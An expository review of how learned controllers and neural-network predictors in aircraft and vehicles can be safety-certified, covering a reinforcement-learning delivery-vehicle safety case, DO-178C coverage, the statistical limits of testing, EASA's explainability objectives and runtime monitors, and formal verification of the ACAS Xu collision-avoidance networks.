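# Interpretability and the safety certification of learned controllers in physical systems

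## What certification asks of a learned controller

A learned controller is a component, trained on data or by trial and error, that chooses the actions of a physical system such as a car, a robot or an aircraft. A learned predictor is a trained component whose output, such as an object's position in a camera image, goes to a controller. Both are usually neural networks, which perform a long series of multiplications and additions using constants, called weights, that are set automatically during training. These networks are opaque, meaning that a person with the file can inspect every weight and still not see why the network acts as it does. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a model produces its outputs, well enough to predict or check them.

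Opacity becomes a practical problem when an authority has to certify a system, that is, formally find that it meets the safety requirements for its use. *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 217 papers and concluded that no certification method yet existed for software that learns its rules from data. In aviation, a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on a standard for such software, ED-324, since 2019. In August 2025 the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE's *WG 114* page now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. Meanwhile, applicants have to argue from standards written for ordinary software. It is an open question whether a network can satisfy those standards, or some substitute for them, while nobody understands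 how it works.

The amount of evidence a learned component needs depends on how it is used. In *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel trained a network to find runway signs in images from a forward-facing camera. The network returns each sign's type and a box around it, and conventional text-recognition software reads the words. The paper considers three uses for the system. In the first, it reads signs aloud to a pilot who can see them anyway. In the second, it brakes the aircraft if the pilot ignores a "do not enter" sign. In the third, it helps to steer an aircraft that has no pilot. Aviation grades components by assurance level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety, and the level sets how much evidence the component needs. The same network would be level D in the first use, level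 C in the second, and level B or A in the third.

### A safety argument for a small vehicle

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery vehicle with a learned controller. Its method, AMLAS-RL, adapts an earlier University of York procedure for building safety cases for machine learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment.

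The vehicle exists only in simulation. It has two wheels with separate speeds and takes 48 range readings, covering 16 directions each for the goal, for unsafe zones that could damage the cargo, and for an obstacle. At each timestep the network turns these readings into two wheel speeds. It was trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a numerical reward. The vehicle gained reward for getting closer to the goal and lost 0.1 for being in an unsafe zone and 10 for hitting the obstacle.

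The safety case's main claim is that the controller is acceptably safe for driving to a goal in this environment. The team split this claim into three requirements, based on knowledge of the task and a hazard analysis. The vehicle must reach its goal before its energy runs out in at least 60% of missions, and it must not spend more than 20 timesteps in unsafe zones. The third requirement is clumsily worded, but the natural reading is that the vehicle may hit the obstacle in at most 10% of missions. The claim follows if these requirements cover the hazards and the controller meets all of them.

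Evidence must show that the controller meets its requirements. The developers ran 1,000 random trials. A separate verification team, whose plan the developers had not seen, then ran 500 random trials and 250 more in which the vehicle started 0.2 to 0.3 metres from the obstacle. The team used a further 5,000 trials to build a Markov model, a simplified map of the vehicle's situations with a probability for each step between them. They then computed the results it implies.

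| Requirement | Developers' trials | Random trials | Starts near the obstacle | Markov model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal with energy left (at least 60%) | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average timesteps in unsafe zones (limit 20) | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
| Hits the obstacle (at most 10%) | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle fails two of the three requirements near the obstacle, so the argument is incomplete. Imrie and colleagues advise returning to the third of the method's six stages, where the teams plan training, testing and verification.

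An assessor would have questions even about the columns that pass. The 60.8% is 304 successes out of 500, four more than the minimum, with a margin of error of about four percentage points in either direction. The 57.6% is 144 out of 250, six short, with a margin of about six points. Neither result establishes whether the true success rate is above or below 60%. The limit on unsafe zones applies to each mission, but the table gives averages, and an average of 15.5 is compatible with many missions above 20. The formal version of the requirements also contains an error. In the paper's numbering, state 2 is a collision and state 3 is arrival, yet the first property requires state 2 to have a probability of at least 0.6, so as written it requires a collision at least 60% of the time. The reported results make sense only if the team used the right numbers in the software, which they probably did,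 but someone would have to check.

All of this evidence comes from the vehicle's behaviour, which the trials record and the Markov model summarises. None of it comes from inside the network. Behavioural evidence may be enough for a requirement as modest as 60%. Whether it could ever be enough for an airliner depends on what inspecting the inside of ordinary software contributes to certification under the existing rules.

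### How engineers assure ordinary avionics software

DO-178C is the standard for software on board aircraft. Engineers following it start with requirements for the whole system, derive high-level requirements for the software, and refine those into low-level requirements detailed enough to write code from. They keep records that link each requirement to the code that implements it and each piece of code back to a requirement. Testers write tests from the requirements, not from the code.

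The next step is structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the code those tests ran. Suppose a requirement allows the thrust reversers to open only if the wheels carry the aircraft's weight and the pilot has pulled the lever. The code contains one decision with two conditions. At level C, the tests must run every statement. At level B, they must also make every decision come out both true and false. At level A, they must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, a criterion called modified condition/decision coverage. Three tests meet that criterion here: one with both conditions true, one with only the weight condition false, and one with only the lever condition false.

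Suppose a programmer left in a second branch that opens the reversers on a maintenance command. No requirement mentions it, so no test written from the requirements reaches it, and the coverage report shows that the branch never ran. Somebody must then delete the branch or explain it. AVSI's *AFE 87* (2020), a report by an aerospace research institute whose project members included Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces two claims to this combination of requirement-based testing and a visible design. The first is that the software does what its designers intended, and the second is that it does nothing else.

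### Where the scheme breaks for a neural network

Level D poses little difficulty. Dmitriev and colleagues examined the standard's eleven development and verification objectives for that level and concluded that the sign network could meet all of them, with the training images counting as part of the requirements and peers reviewing them as they would a text. Level C adds low-level requirements and structural coverage, and both are a problem for the network.

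Engineers cannot link a learned network's weights to requirements the way they link ordinary code. If one weight in the sign network is 0.37, no requirement explains why it is not 0.41. Training adjusted all the weights together to reduce the total error on the training images, and each weight's effect on any output depends on thousands of others. AVSI made the general point that engineers can extract every weight and connection, but that this information does not describe the intended behaviour, so they cannot trace the network back to its requirements. Without that trace, the second claim, that the software does nothing beyond its purpose, loses its usual support.

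The requirements are also incomplete. Engineers can specify exactly when thrust reversers may open, but nobody can specify exactly which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian, who may be in a wheelchair, under an umbrella or half hidden. This is a large part of the reason for training a network. For the technology of its time, AVSI rejected using the training set as the specification, because the set may be incomplete and isn't guaranteed to represent the inputs the system will receive.

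This second problem, the lack of a complete specification, has little to do with opacity. Rueß and Burton (2022), in *Safe AI*, separate difficulties that come from the task from those that come from the technique. Their example is automatic emergency braking. Certification regimes assume a correct and complete specification before operation, but nobody can write one for an open road, whatever kind of software does the braking. Even if engineers could fully interpret the network, they would still lack a complete definition of a pedestrian. Interpretability can at most help them see which definition the network uses in practice.

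Structural coverage fails for a different reason. A typical artificial neuron computes

output = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b)

where the x's are its inputs, the w's its weights and b a constant. The program that runs the network is a short loop that does this over and over. A single image executes every multiplication in it, so one test gives complete statement coverage. The only decision is whether the sum is above zero, and a handful of varied images will usually push most neurons to both sides. The coverage report comes back full after an afternoon's work and says almost nothing about whether the network confuses a sign with a billboard. In ordinary code each branch is a distinction that a programmer drew on purpose, so running it tests something. A network's distinctions lie in its numbers and in the combinations of active neurons: a hundred neurons allow up to 2¹⁰⁰ on-off patterns, roughly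 a 1 followed by 30 zeros.

Researchers have proposed replacements, such as neuron coverage, the share of neurons that a set of tests activates. AVSI found that each proposal came with its own criterion and that nobody had established how the criteria relate to one another or to the older criteria. Dmitriev and colleagues list neuron coverage as a candidate remedy for the higher assurance levels, but say it needs further analysis before anyone can match it to a level.

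### Why testing alone cannot fill the gap

One could give up on the inside of the network and simply test it for long enough. For rare failures the arithmetic is discouraging.

If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After T hours without a failure, a tester can rule out, at 95% confidence, any rate that would give such a run a chance of 5% or less. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λ = 2.996/T, so the test supports a failure rate below about 3/T.

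Aviation's usual figure for catastrophic failures is one per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and a single aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/T rule, the tester needs 3 billion failure-free hours to demonstrate this rate, which would take one aircraft flying day and night about 340,000 years.

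*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper by Butler and Finelli also from 1993, starts from a requirement ten times as strict, a one in a billion chance of failure over a ten-hour mission. At that rate, waiting for a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. An observer with no prior opinion of a program, after watching it run for t hours without failure, should believe it has a 50:50 chance of running for another t hours without failure. By the same formula, 1,000 hours without failure leave about a 1% chance of failure in the next ten.

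These calculations apply to all software, including the hand-written software that flies today, and the obvious ways around them fail for learned and hand-written software alike. One is to fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli did this with data from a real experiment, in which six repairs had cut one program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to under 0.1%. By the trend they fitted, the program would need 23 repairs in all, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

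Redundancy is another proposed way around the testing problem. Three teams write the program separately, and the system follows the majority. If each version errs once in a million runs, with one run per second, and the errors are independent, the trio fails about once in a hundred million hours. If the errors coincide, it could fail about once in a hundred hours. Finding out which is the case requires observing coincident errors, which brings back the original testing problem. In a well-known experiment that Butler and Finelli recount, 27 versions of one program failed together far more often than independence would predict. Dmitriev and colleagues suggest using dissimilar redundant networks to bring a component down from level C to level D. But networks trained on the same images seem at least as likely to share blind spots as programmers working from the same specification.

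Simulation makes much longer tests feasible, but it changes the conclusion less. Ten thousand machines, each running a simulated aircraft a thousand times faster than real time, would complete 3 billion hours in under two weeks. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) looked back at their earlier paper and accepted that cheap computing had made far longer tests feasible. They added that other doubts then set the limit, such as whether the test equipment and the program that judges each result are correct. For a learned component, another doubt is whether the simulator produces difficult situations as often as the world does. The delivery vehicle stayed within its limit on unsafe zones when trials began at random points but exceeded it when they began near the obstacle, with nothing else changed.

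The same rule makes lower levels practical to test. A claim of less than one failure in 100,000 hours needs 300,000 hours without a failure, which a hundred units can accumulate in about four months. The rule also limits what a small test set can support. Dmitriev and colleagues required the sign network to be right 95% of the time and tested it on about 50 real photographs as well as synthetic ones. If each photograph counts as one trial, even a perfect score on 50 only supports an error rate below about 6%. They describe the real-world part as a demonstration of the concept, which seems fair.

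Testing cannot demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, so ordinary flight software has never been shown to meet that standard either. The rules accommodate this. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the figure formally excludes software faults. AVSI describes the treatment of software in aircraft safety assessments as purely qualitative, with an unstated assumption that disciplined development, including traceable requirements and coverage analysis, gives enough confidence that a design error will not cause the hazard. How much confidence such development justifies is disputed. Littlewood and Strigini complained that after twenty years the profession had collected little hard evidence on how well its recommended practices work.

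Neither a network nor conventional code comes with a proven failure rate, but conventional code has a visible design that an assessor can examine, and a network mostly lacks one, so certifying a network requires other support. The candidates are formal verification, which proves mathematically that a model has a stated property for every input in a stated range; a runtime monitor, which checks the system during operation and can hand control to a simpler one; conformal prediction, which puts a statistical region around a model's output without examining the model's internals; and interpretability.

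### Four uses of interpretability in a safety case

Interpretability can mean that a person can read a model as a whole, as one reads a decision tree with a dozen branches, and work out what it will do for any input. It can also mean that a person can get an explanation of one output, typically a heat map that marks the parts of an image that most influenced the answer. The difference matters because safety claims, such as "the controller never accelerates towards an obstacle", mostly cover all inputs. Reading the whole model could in principle establish such a claim. A thousand explanations of single outputs cover only a thousand inputs, so they have the same statistical limits as a thousand tests, although each may contain more information than a pass or fail. AVSI judged most explanation methods to be heuristic, good for testing a developer's hypothesis about a model but not for extracting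 firm rules from it.

The most modest use of interpretability in a safety case is finding faults before approval. A network can give correct answers for a bad reason that happens to hold in the test data. AVSI illustrates this with a military classifier that supposedly learned to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones by the weather, because the enemy photographs were taken on overcast days. Its footnote cites *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, so the anecdote is better used to describe the danger than as evidence that it occurred. Explanations of single outputs are already useful for finding such faults, since one heat map centred on the sky is enough reason for the developers to re-examine their data. Simpler methods can also find faults. Dmitriev and colleagues reviewed their network's detection failures one by one, without looking inside the network, and found that the main causes were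 too few training images for some conditions and badly placed boxes in the synthetic data. Their method starts from failures, though, so it would miss a network that has so far been right for the wrong reason.

Interpretability is much harder to use to support the claim that unintended behaviour is absent, as structural coverage does for ordinary code. The US Federal Aviation Administration has explored a more general way of stating what an applicant must show. One of its three properties, innocuity, requires that any part of the implementation not needed for the intended behaviour have no unacceptable effect on safety. In an example from Imrie and colleagues, a delivery vehicle might collect its full reward and meet every requirement while always driving in reverse, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries the goods. Someone who thinks of reversing can test for it, but the purpose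 of reading the model would be to catch behaviours that nobody thought of. Explanations of individual outputs are not enough for this, because a person needs to read the whole model, or at least have a trustworthy account of everything in it that can affect the output.

Interpretability can also help people oversee a system in operation. A pilot or safety driver who must decide within seconds whether to take over needs a short, correct indication of what the system has perceived and whether it is outside the conditions it can handle, rather than a complete account of the network. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has set objectives for this kind of information, which it calls explainability, in non-binding guidance. AVSI cites work in which people lost trust in a robot guide after it made navigation errors, and regained it when the robot apologised or explained itself at the right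 moment. This is evidence that explanations can restore trust, but for safety they should raise trust when the system is right and lower it when the system is wrong. A well-timed apology can raise trust in a robot that is still unreliable.

The remaining use comes after an accident, when investigators have to establish why the system acted as it did and whether other units will do the same. Some of this needs only good records. If the weights are fixed and the vehicle stored its inputs, investigators can replay the event, change one input at a time and see when the decision changes. In the last stage of the method by Imrie and colleagues, the team logs the sequence of states around each failure, looks for the decision that led to it, and may then add a rule that overrides the network in that situation. An explanation of one output is suited to investigating a single event, but whether the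 same fault would appear in other circumstances is again a question about the whole model.

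## European aviation rules on explaining machine learning

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft for the European Union, wants explanations from anyone who puts machine learning on board. Its most detailed final guidance is Issue 2 of a concept paper on machine learning, which it published in March 2024. The 283-page paper lists objectives for applicants, the companies that seek approval. It covers networks that learn from labelled examples and, more briefly, from unlabelled data, and it leaves reinforcement learning for a later issue. EASA calls explainability a key property that any safety-related AI system should have, but the paper's objectives don't require a network to be interpretable before it can fly.

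EASA grades these systems by assurance level, which depends on how severe a failure would be, as for ordinary avionics, and by AI level, which depends on who makes the decisions. At Level 1 the system informs or advises, and a person decides and acts. At Level 2 the system can choose and carry out actions, but a person oversees it and can override it at any time. At Level 3 it has full authority, with a person monitoring remotely or nobody involved. The runway-sign network would be roughly Level 1 when it reads signs to the pilot, Level 2 when it brakes, and Level 3 when it helps steer an aircraft with no pilot. The two grades are largely independent. A display that only sharpens what the pilot sees has the lowest AI level, but its failure could be critical if the pilot relies on it to land.

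### Explanations for engineers and for pilots

EASA defines explainability as the capability to provide people with "understandable, reliable, and relevant information" on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. Researchers sometimes define it differently. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes it as the degree to which humans can understand a system's internal workings and decisions. A system can meet the first definition without meeting the second. Suppose a cockpit assistant recommends a diversion airport and lists fuel and crosswind as the deciding factors. If they were, the pilot has an explanation in EASA's sense, even if the pilot understands nothing about the network.

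EASA distinguishes two kinds of explainability, based on who needs the information. Development and post-operations explainability is for developers, certification authorities, maintenance staff and accident investigators, who want to know how the model's inputs relate to its outputs, what its limits are, and whether the training data biased it. Operational explainability is for end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers, who need information they can act on during the task.

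EASA wrote ten objectives, EXP-10 to EXP-19, for explanations given to end users. Explanations should be clear, help the user judge whether a decision is appropriate, and come at the right moment. For example, a system that can lower the landing gear should inform the crew beforehand, because the gear changes the aircraft's performance. When time is critical, EASA sees no benefit in a real-time explanation. Under EXP-17, the applicant should also ensure that each explanation is valid. EASA suggests ways of meeting the six objectives before this one but none for EXP-17, which may be the hardest of the ten to meet. An explanation that doesn't match what the network computed would be more likely to mislead the pilot if it were clear and well timed.

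The need for operational explanations rises with the AI level, then disappears at full autonomy. For systems that only augment a person's perception, EASA considers the existing rules on cockpit design sufficient. Systems that advise people or work alongside them need explanations. A fully autonomous system has no end user to receive explanations during the operation, so engineers have to do any checking.

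### Nine objectives for engineers, authorities and investigators

EXP-01 to EXP-09 cover that side. The table matches them to the four uses of interpretability in a safety case: finding faults before approval, showing that the system has no unintended behaviour, overseeing it in operation, and investigating accidents.

| Objective | What the applicant should do | Main use | Requires understanding the network? |
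|---|---|---|---|
| EXP-01 | List the people, other than end users, who need explanations | Planning for the other objectives | No |
| EXP-02 | Describe what each group needs | Finding faults; absence of unintended behaviour | No |
| EXP-03 | Choose and document methods that explain the model, its outputs, or both | Finding faults; absence of unintended behaviour | To some degree |
| EXP-04 | Build in an indication of confidence in the output | Oversight | No |
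| EXP-05 | Monitor whether inputs stay within the approved conditions | Oversight | No |
| EXP-06 | Monitor whether outputs stay within performance limits | Oversight | No |
| EXP-07 | Monitor whether confidence stays at the specified level | Oversight | No |
| EXP-08 | Record the results of these three monitors | Oversight | No |
| EXP-09 | Record the data needed to explain behaviour afterwards, and provide means to retrieve it | Oversight; investigation | No |

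Under EXP-02, EASA expects explanations to serve at least three goals: strengthening the link between input and output, detecting bias that remains in the trained model, and supporting the claim that unintended behaviours are absent. For ordinary code, structural coverage helps to support this last claim.

EXP-03 is the only one of the nine objectives that calls for insight into the model, and it leaves the applicant a wide choice of methods. For image networks, EASA's examples of methods that explain the whole model include pictures of what its filters respond to and images that most strongly activate parts of it. Its examples for single outputs include heat maps and local approximations. A local approximation is a simple model that engineers fit to the network's outputs on slight variations of one input, so they can build it without access to the weights. EASA calls these examples illustrative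 and describes the area as one of current research. It sets no measure of how good an explanation must be.

An applicant could therefore submit several hundred heat maps under EXP-03, which might expose a bias but would cover only the images tested. A strict assessor could object that the chosen methods must meet the needs listed under EXP-02, which include the absence of unintended behaviour. A lenient one could accept the heat maps and rely on testing for everything else. The wording permits both readings, so whether EASA's guidance requires interpretability depends largely on which one the assessor adopts.

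EASA treats explanations as an addition to other evidence, not a substitute for it. It calls learning assurance (the planned checks on data, training and testing) a prerequisite, and says explainability is impractical without the confidence those checks give. It also acknowledges that these checks may not make a neural network's inner design transparent enough.

The remaining six objectives concern equipment around the network. EXP-05 requires engineers to specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the system is designed and approved to work, and to provide a monitor that detects when inputs leave that domain in either range or distribution. A range check is easy for a quantity such as altitude but almost useless for a camera, because pixel values always lie between the same minimum and maximum, even when the image shows something unlike anything in the network's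 training data. Checking the distribution means judging whether a new image resembles the ones the developers planned for. This is a hard statistical problem, but engineers can work on it without knowing how the network produces its outputs.

EXP-06 has a different difficulty. A monitor can't measure the network's error directly because nobody knows the true answer in flight. It can check whether an output is plausible, such as whether an estimated position has jumped 40 metres in a tenth of a second, or it can compare the output with another sensor's reading. A steady, plausible error may pass the first check.

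For EXP-09, EASA gives three reasons to record data. Airlines need records to monitor safe use, applicants need them to see whether conditions are drifting from those assumed in the design, and official investigators need them after an accident. The recording should start automatically and should let investigators reconstruct the sequence of inputs and outputs. On an aircraft, the data for accident investigation should be stored in crashworthy memory. With these records, investigators could replay an event, provided the developers have kept the exact version of the network.

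### A conformal wrapper as the indication of confidence

Under EXP-04, the confidence indication may rest on actual measurements or on a quantification of uncertainty. A conformal wrapper seems a natural candidate, since it uses held-out examples to compute a region around each output that contains the true value with a chosen probability. For example, if a network estimates how far an aircraft is from the centreline of a taxiway, a wrapper set to 95% might report 1.2 metres to the left, give or take 0.8 metres. The 0.8-metre margin is calculated from measured errors, which does not require understanding how the network works.

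Whether this satisfies EXP-04 depends on the kind of wrapper. The simplest kind adds the same margin to every output. A constant margin of 0.8 metres reflects the network's past performance, but it gives the crew no reason to trust one estimate less than another. Other kinds widen the region when the input looks difficult, which is closer to indicating confidence in a particular output.

EXP-07 also calls for a monitor, which is only useful if the margin varies. Engineers could then set a limit, say 2 metres, and have the system alert the pilot whenever the region grows beyond it. They would have to use ordinary safety engineering to justify the limit from the width of the taxiway and the time the pilot needs to react.

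However, the 95% is an average over all conditions, and the probability can be much lower in some of them. If 90% of the operation is in clear weather, where the region contains the true position 98% of the time, and 10% is in fog, where it does so 68% of the time, the average is 95%. The probability also holds only if new inputs resemble the calibration data, the held-out examples that set the margin, so the wrapper needs the input monitoring of EXP-05. And 95% is low by aviation standards. A system that makes one estimate per second would produce about 180 regions an hour that miss the true position. Most of those misses may be harmless, but the rest of the system has to be able to tolerate them.

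With these precautions, a wrapper with a variable region could plausibly meet both objectives, but it would fit EASA's definition of explainability less well. An engineer or pilot can use the region to judge how far to rely on a result, whereas the definition concerns how the system produced it. Because EASA has placed a reliability measure under explainability, an applicant could satisfy the objective without explaining anything in the everyday sense.

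### When the black box stays closed

EASA also planned for applicants who cannot meet all of this. The 2021 draft of its first concept paper accepted that it might not be possible to open the "AI black box" to the extent required. Issue 2 sets out a procedure for such cases, called AI safety risk mitigation.

Under objective SRM-01, the applicant should first plan the work for all the other objectives and then decide whether that work covers explainability and learning assurance well enough. If a gap remains, the applicant should consider how critical the component is, how much authority it has, and what in-service experience exists. Extra protection is more likely to be necessary when the component is more critical or the AI level is higher. SRM-02 then calls for that protection. EASA's main suggestion is a runtime monitor that watches the component's output and, when something goes wrong,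 disables the AI system and hands over to a traditional backup. Where it makes sense, users may also get a switch to turn the function off.

In the taxiway example, a separate monitoring program could compare the network's estimated position with satellite navigation and an airport map, and apply the brakes if they differ by more than 3 metres. Engineers could write that program in ordinary code, trace it to requirements and measure its structural coverage. The safety argument would then depend mainly on the monitoring program and the brakes, and much less on understanding the network.

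This works well when an independent check exists and stopping is safe. A taxiing aircraft can usually stop, but one about to touch down cannot, so its backup must be able to fly it. For some tasks, such as recognising pedestrians, there may be no simple check. EASA recognises part of this problem, saying that the monitor may need a suitable degree of independence from the learned component. If both use the same camera, a fault in it can affect both at once.

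The provision can compensate only for gaps in explainability and learning assurance, so an applicant can't use a monitor to make up for a missing safety assessment or weak information security.

### The limit on assurance levels

EASA does not accept learned components for every use, even with a complete set of explanations. In Issue 2, it says it will initially refuse applications in which a learned component includes items at assurance level A or B. Components that learn from unlabelled data may include only level D items. An applicant could therefore seek approval for the sign network to read signs aloud (level D) and to brake (level C), but not to help steer an aircraft with no pilot. The restriction appears to be tighter in air traffic management, where EASA also excludes software at a grade that its table places alongside level C.

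EASA attributes the limit to little experience with the guidance and the lack of accepted ways to meet some demanding objectives at the highest levels. One such objective is a quantified bound on how much worse a model may perform on new data than on its training data. EASA considers such bounds especially immature for components trained on unlabelled data. Better explanations might help, but EASA does not say they would lift the limit.

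EASA also says that, for now, applicants should not reduce the assurance level of items inside a learned component. Read literally, this means they cannot use redundancy, such as the dissimilar networks Dmitriev and colleagues suggested, to justify a lower level. A conventional monitor can still make the aircraft safer, but it does not lower the assurance level required for the network inside the component.

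### What has changed since 2024

EASA has since begun turning the guidance into rules. On 10 November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness, with associated means of compliance and guidance (Czech CAA, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). The three-month consultation covered AI assistance and human-AI teaming (Levels 1 and 2), according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025).

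This proposal sets out a general framework for all of aviation. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA says that a second proposal will link the framework to existing aviation regulations. EASA's terms of reference for the task list the fields whose rules it intends to amend, including aircrew, air traffic controllers, air traffic management, drone airspace and aerodromes. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation* gave 2026 as the date for the second proposal. EASA did not include that proposal in the recent publications it listed for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026. But Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that month that the agency was moving towards requirements for specific domains.

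EASA (2026) published Proposed Issue 3 of its concept paper on 3 June 2026 and invited comments until 12 August. The draft extends the technical guidance to reinforcement learning, symbolic AI (which reasons with explicit rules and facts) and Level 3 systems. For the first time, EASA's guidance would cover controllers trained by trial and error, as the simulated delivery vehicle was.

EASA has also changed how it describes explainability. Its 2024 definition was about how a system produces its results. Its September 2026 conference paper (EASA, 2026) refers instead to the information that users, organisations and authorities need to understand a system's "intended function, limitations, assumptions and outputs". An applicant could supply all of this from good documentation, testing and monitoring, with hardly any account of the network's internal workings. The conference paper is a summary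 for other regulators and not a legal text, so its wording may be looser than EASA's rules will be. If the rules adopt the same wording, EASA will be asking for transparency about the system more than for interpretability of the model.

Safety risk mitigation remains in the framework, at least by name. Halldale lists it with explainability as an element of the framework in the 2025 proposal. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about Proposed Issue 3, also lists it as one of four building blocks but connects it with advanced automation. That would be a change of emphasis from 2024, when EASA offered it for any system that could be only partly explained. EASA's conference paper has no separate heading for it and mentions override and recovery under human oversight.

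It is less clear whether EASA will keep the limit on assurance levels. EASA said in 2024 that it would revisit the limit once it had gained experience. The conference paper does not repeat or withdraw the limit, and says only that the assurance effort should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the system. Proposed Issue 3 adds Level 3, but this does not show whether the limit will change, because a system can have full authority over a task whose failure would be minor. Issue 2 was still the latest final version in September 2026, so its refusal of levels A and B remains EASA's last firm statement on the limit.

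### Which of these documents bind an applicant

The concept papers are not binding by themselves. EASA states that Issue 2 is not definitive guidance and that following it does not guarantee approval. However, EASA can bring the material into a particular certification project, and the applicant must then address it.

The most direct way to make EASA's voluntary machine learning objectives binding is through a special condition, an extra requirement that an authority sets when existing rules do not cover a new technology. EASA's special condition *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) followed a proposal to embed a neural network in an aircraft system. EASA found that its specifications for small aeroplanes did not adequately address explainability. The condition requires applicants to show that they meet each applicable objective in Issue 1 of EASA's concept paper, which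 makes those objectives mandatory for any project to which EASA applies the condition. EASA supplied no separate means of compliance with the condition.

The UK's Civil Aviation Authority has put a special condition on machine learning out for consultation. The text reproduces EASA's 2022 document and still refers to Issue 1, which covers only Level 1 systems and which EASA has since replaced. The consultation creates no duty, but if the authority adopts the condition and applies it to a project, that applicant will have to meet objectives that EASA has revised.

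The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but it applies to aircraft indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation regulation so that lawmakers must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components. EASA presents the 2025 proposal as its response to those requirements. One of them, Article 13, requires systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. This is closer to EASA's operational explainability than to interpreting a model as a whole. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, map EASA's ethics objectives to Article 13 and to the articles on risk management, data and human oversight.

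The 2025 proposal is not binding. Even after EASA's specifications and means of compliance are adopted, applicants can generally show in another way that a product meets the underlying law. The second proposal is meant to prepare amendments to the aviation regulations, which would be directly binding.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration published the first version of its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* in 2024. The roadmap sets out principles and planned work for the agency and its partners. It distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. Its approach is to start with low-risk uses and rely on industry standards. Because the roadmap places no obligations on applicants, it has no counterpart to EXP-01 to EXP-09, and American applicants have to agree with the agency, project by project,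 on what evidence is sufficient.

The main forthcoming industry standard, called ARP6983 by SAE International and ED-324 by EUROCAE, is still a draft. Publication alone would not make it binding. DO-178C, also an industry standard, matters because authorities accept it as a way of complying with their rules. EASA has said it will use the new standard's progress to complete its own suggested means of compliance, so the standard may have to provide some of the practical answers missing from EXP-03.

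## Collision-avoidance networks checked by proof

An applicant who cannot explain a network may still be able to prove something about it. Researchers have tried many times to prove properties of the same 45 small networks. A team from Stanford University and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory developed the networks for an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells a drone when to turn to avoid another aircraft.

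### A table of 600 million scores

Once a second, ACAS Xu takes in seven quantities: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's direction from the drone, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the system's own previous advice. It returns one of five answers. "Clear of conflict" means that the drone need not turn. The other four are turns to the left or right, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees).

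The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process rather than writing rules for choosing among actions. In this model, each action leads to various next situations with given probabilities. The designers set penalties for collisions and disruptive alerts, and a computer then calculated how good each action is in each situation and stored the scores in a table. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the full table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it by a factor of 180, which left 120 million situations with five scores each, but these 600 million numbers still needed more than 2 gigabytes. Older certified aircraft computers have room for about 120 megabytes.

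Julian and colleagues therefore trained a network to reproduce the scores. It needed only 2.4 megabytes but took 50 times as long as the table to give an answer, so they replaced it with 45 smaller networks. There is one for each combination of the five possible previous answers and nine values of the time to lost vertical separation. Each takes the other five quantities as inputs and returns five scores. In the version that later researchers adopted, each network has six layers of 50 units and about 13,000 weights. In ten million simulated encounters, the final networks did about as well as the table, with 1.45 near mid-air collisions per 10,000 encounters compared with 1.47 for the table.

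The table doesn't show the reasons for its scores either. An engineer can look up that a weak left turn scores better than a strong one at some distance and angle, but the reason depends on the probabilities and penalties of everything that might happen next. However, the table is a complete list of its behaviour, so a program can go through every entry, and an engineer can correct one without touching the rest. The designers lost that list when they compressed the table into a network. The network also accepts all the values between the table's entries, and a change to one weight can alter its scores anywhere.

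### Proof by cases

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) presented a way to prove statements about such networks. Suppose an engineer wants to prove that a network never outputs "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and closing. The method searches for a counterexample by combining the network's equations with the limits on the inputs and the negation of the property. Any solution is an input that violates the property. If no solution exists, the property holds for every input within the limits, including those nobody tested.

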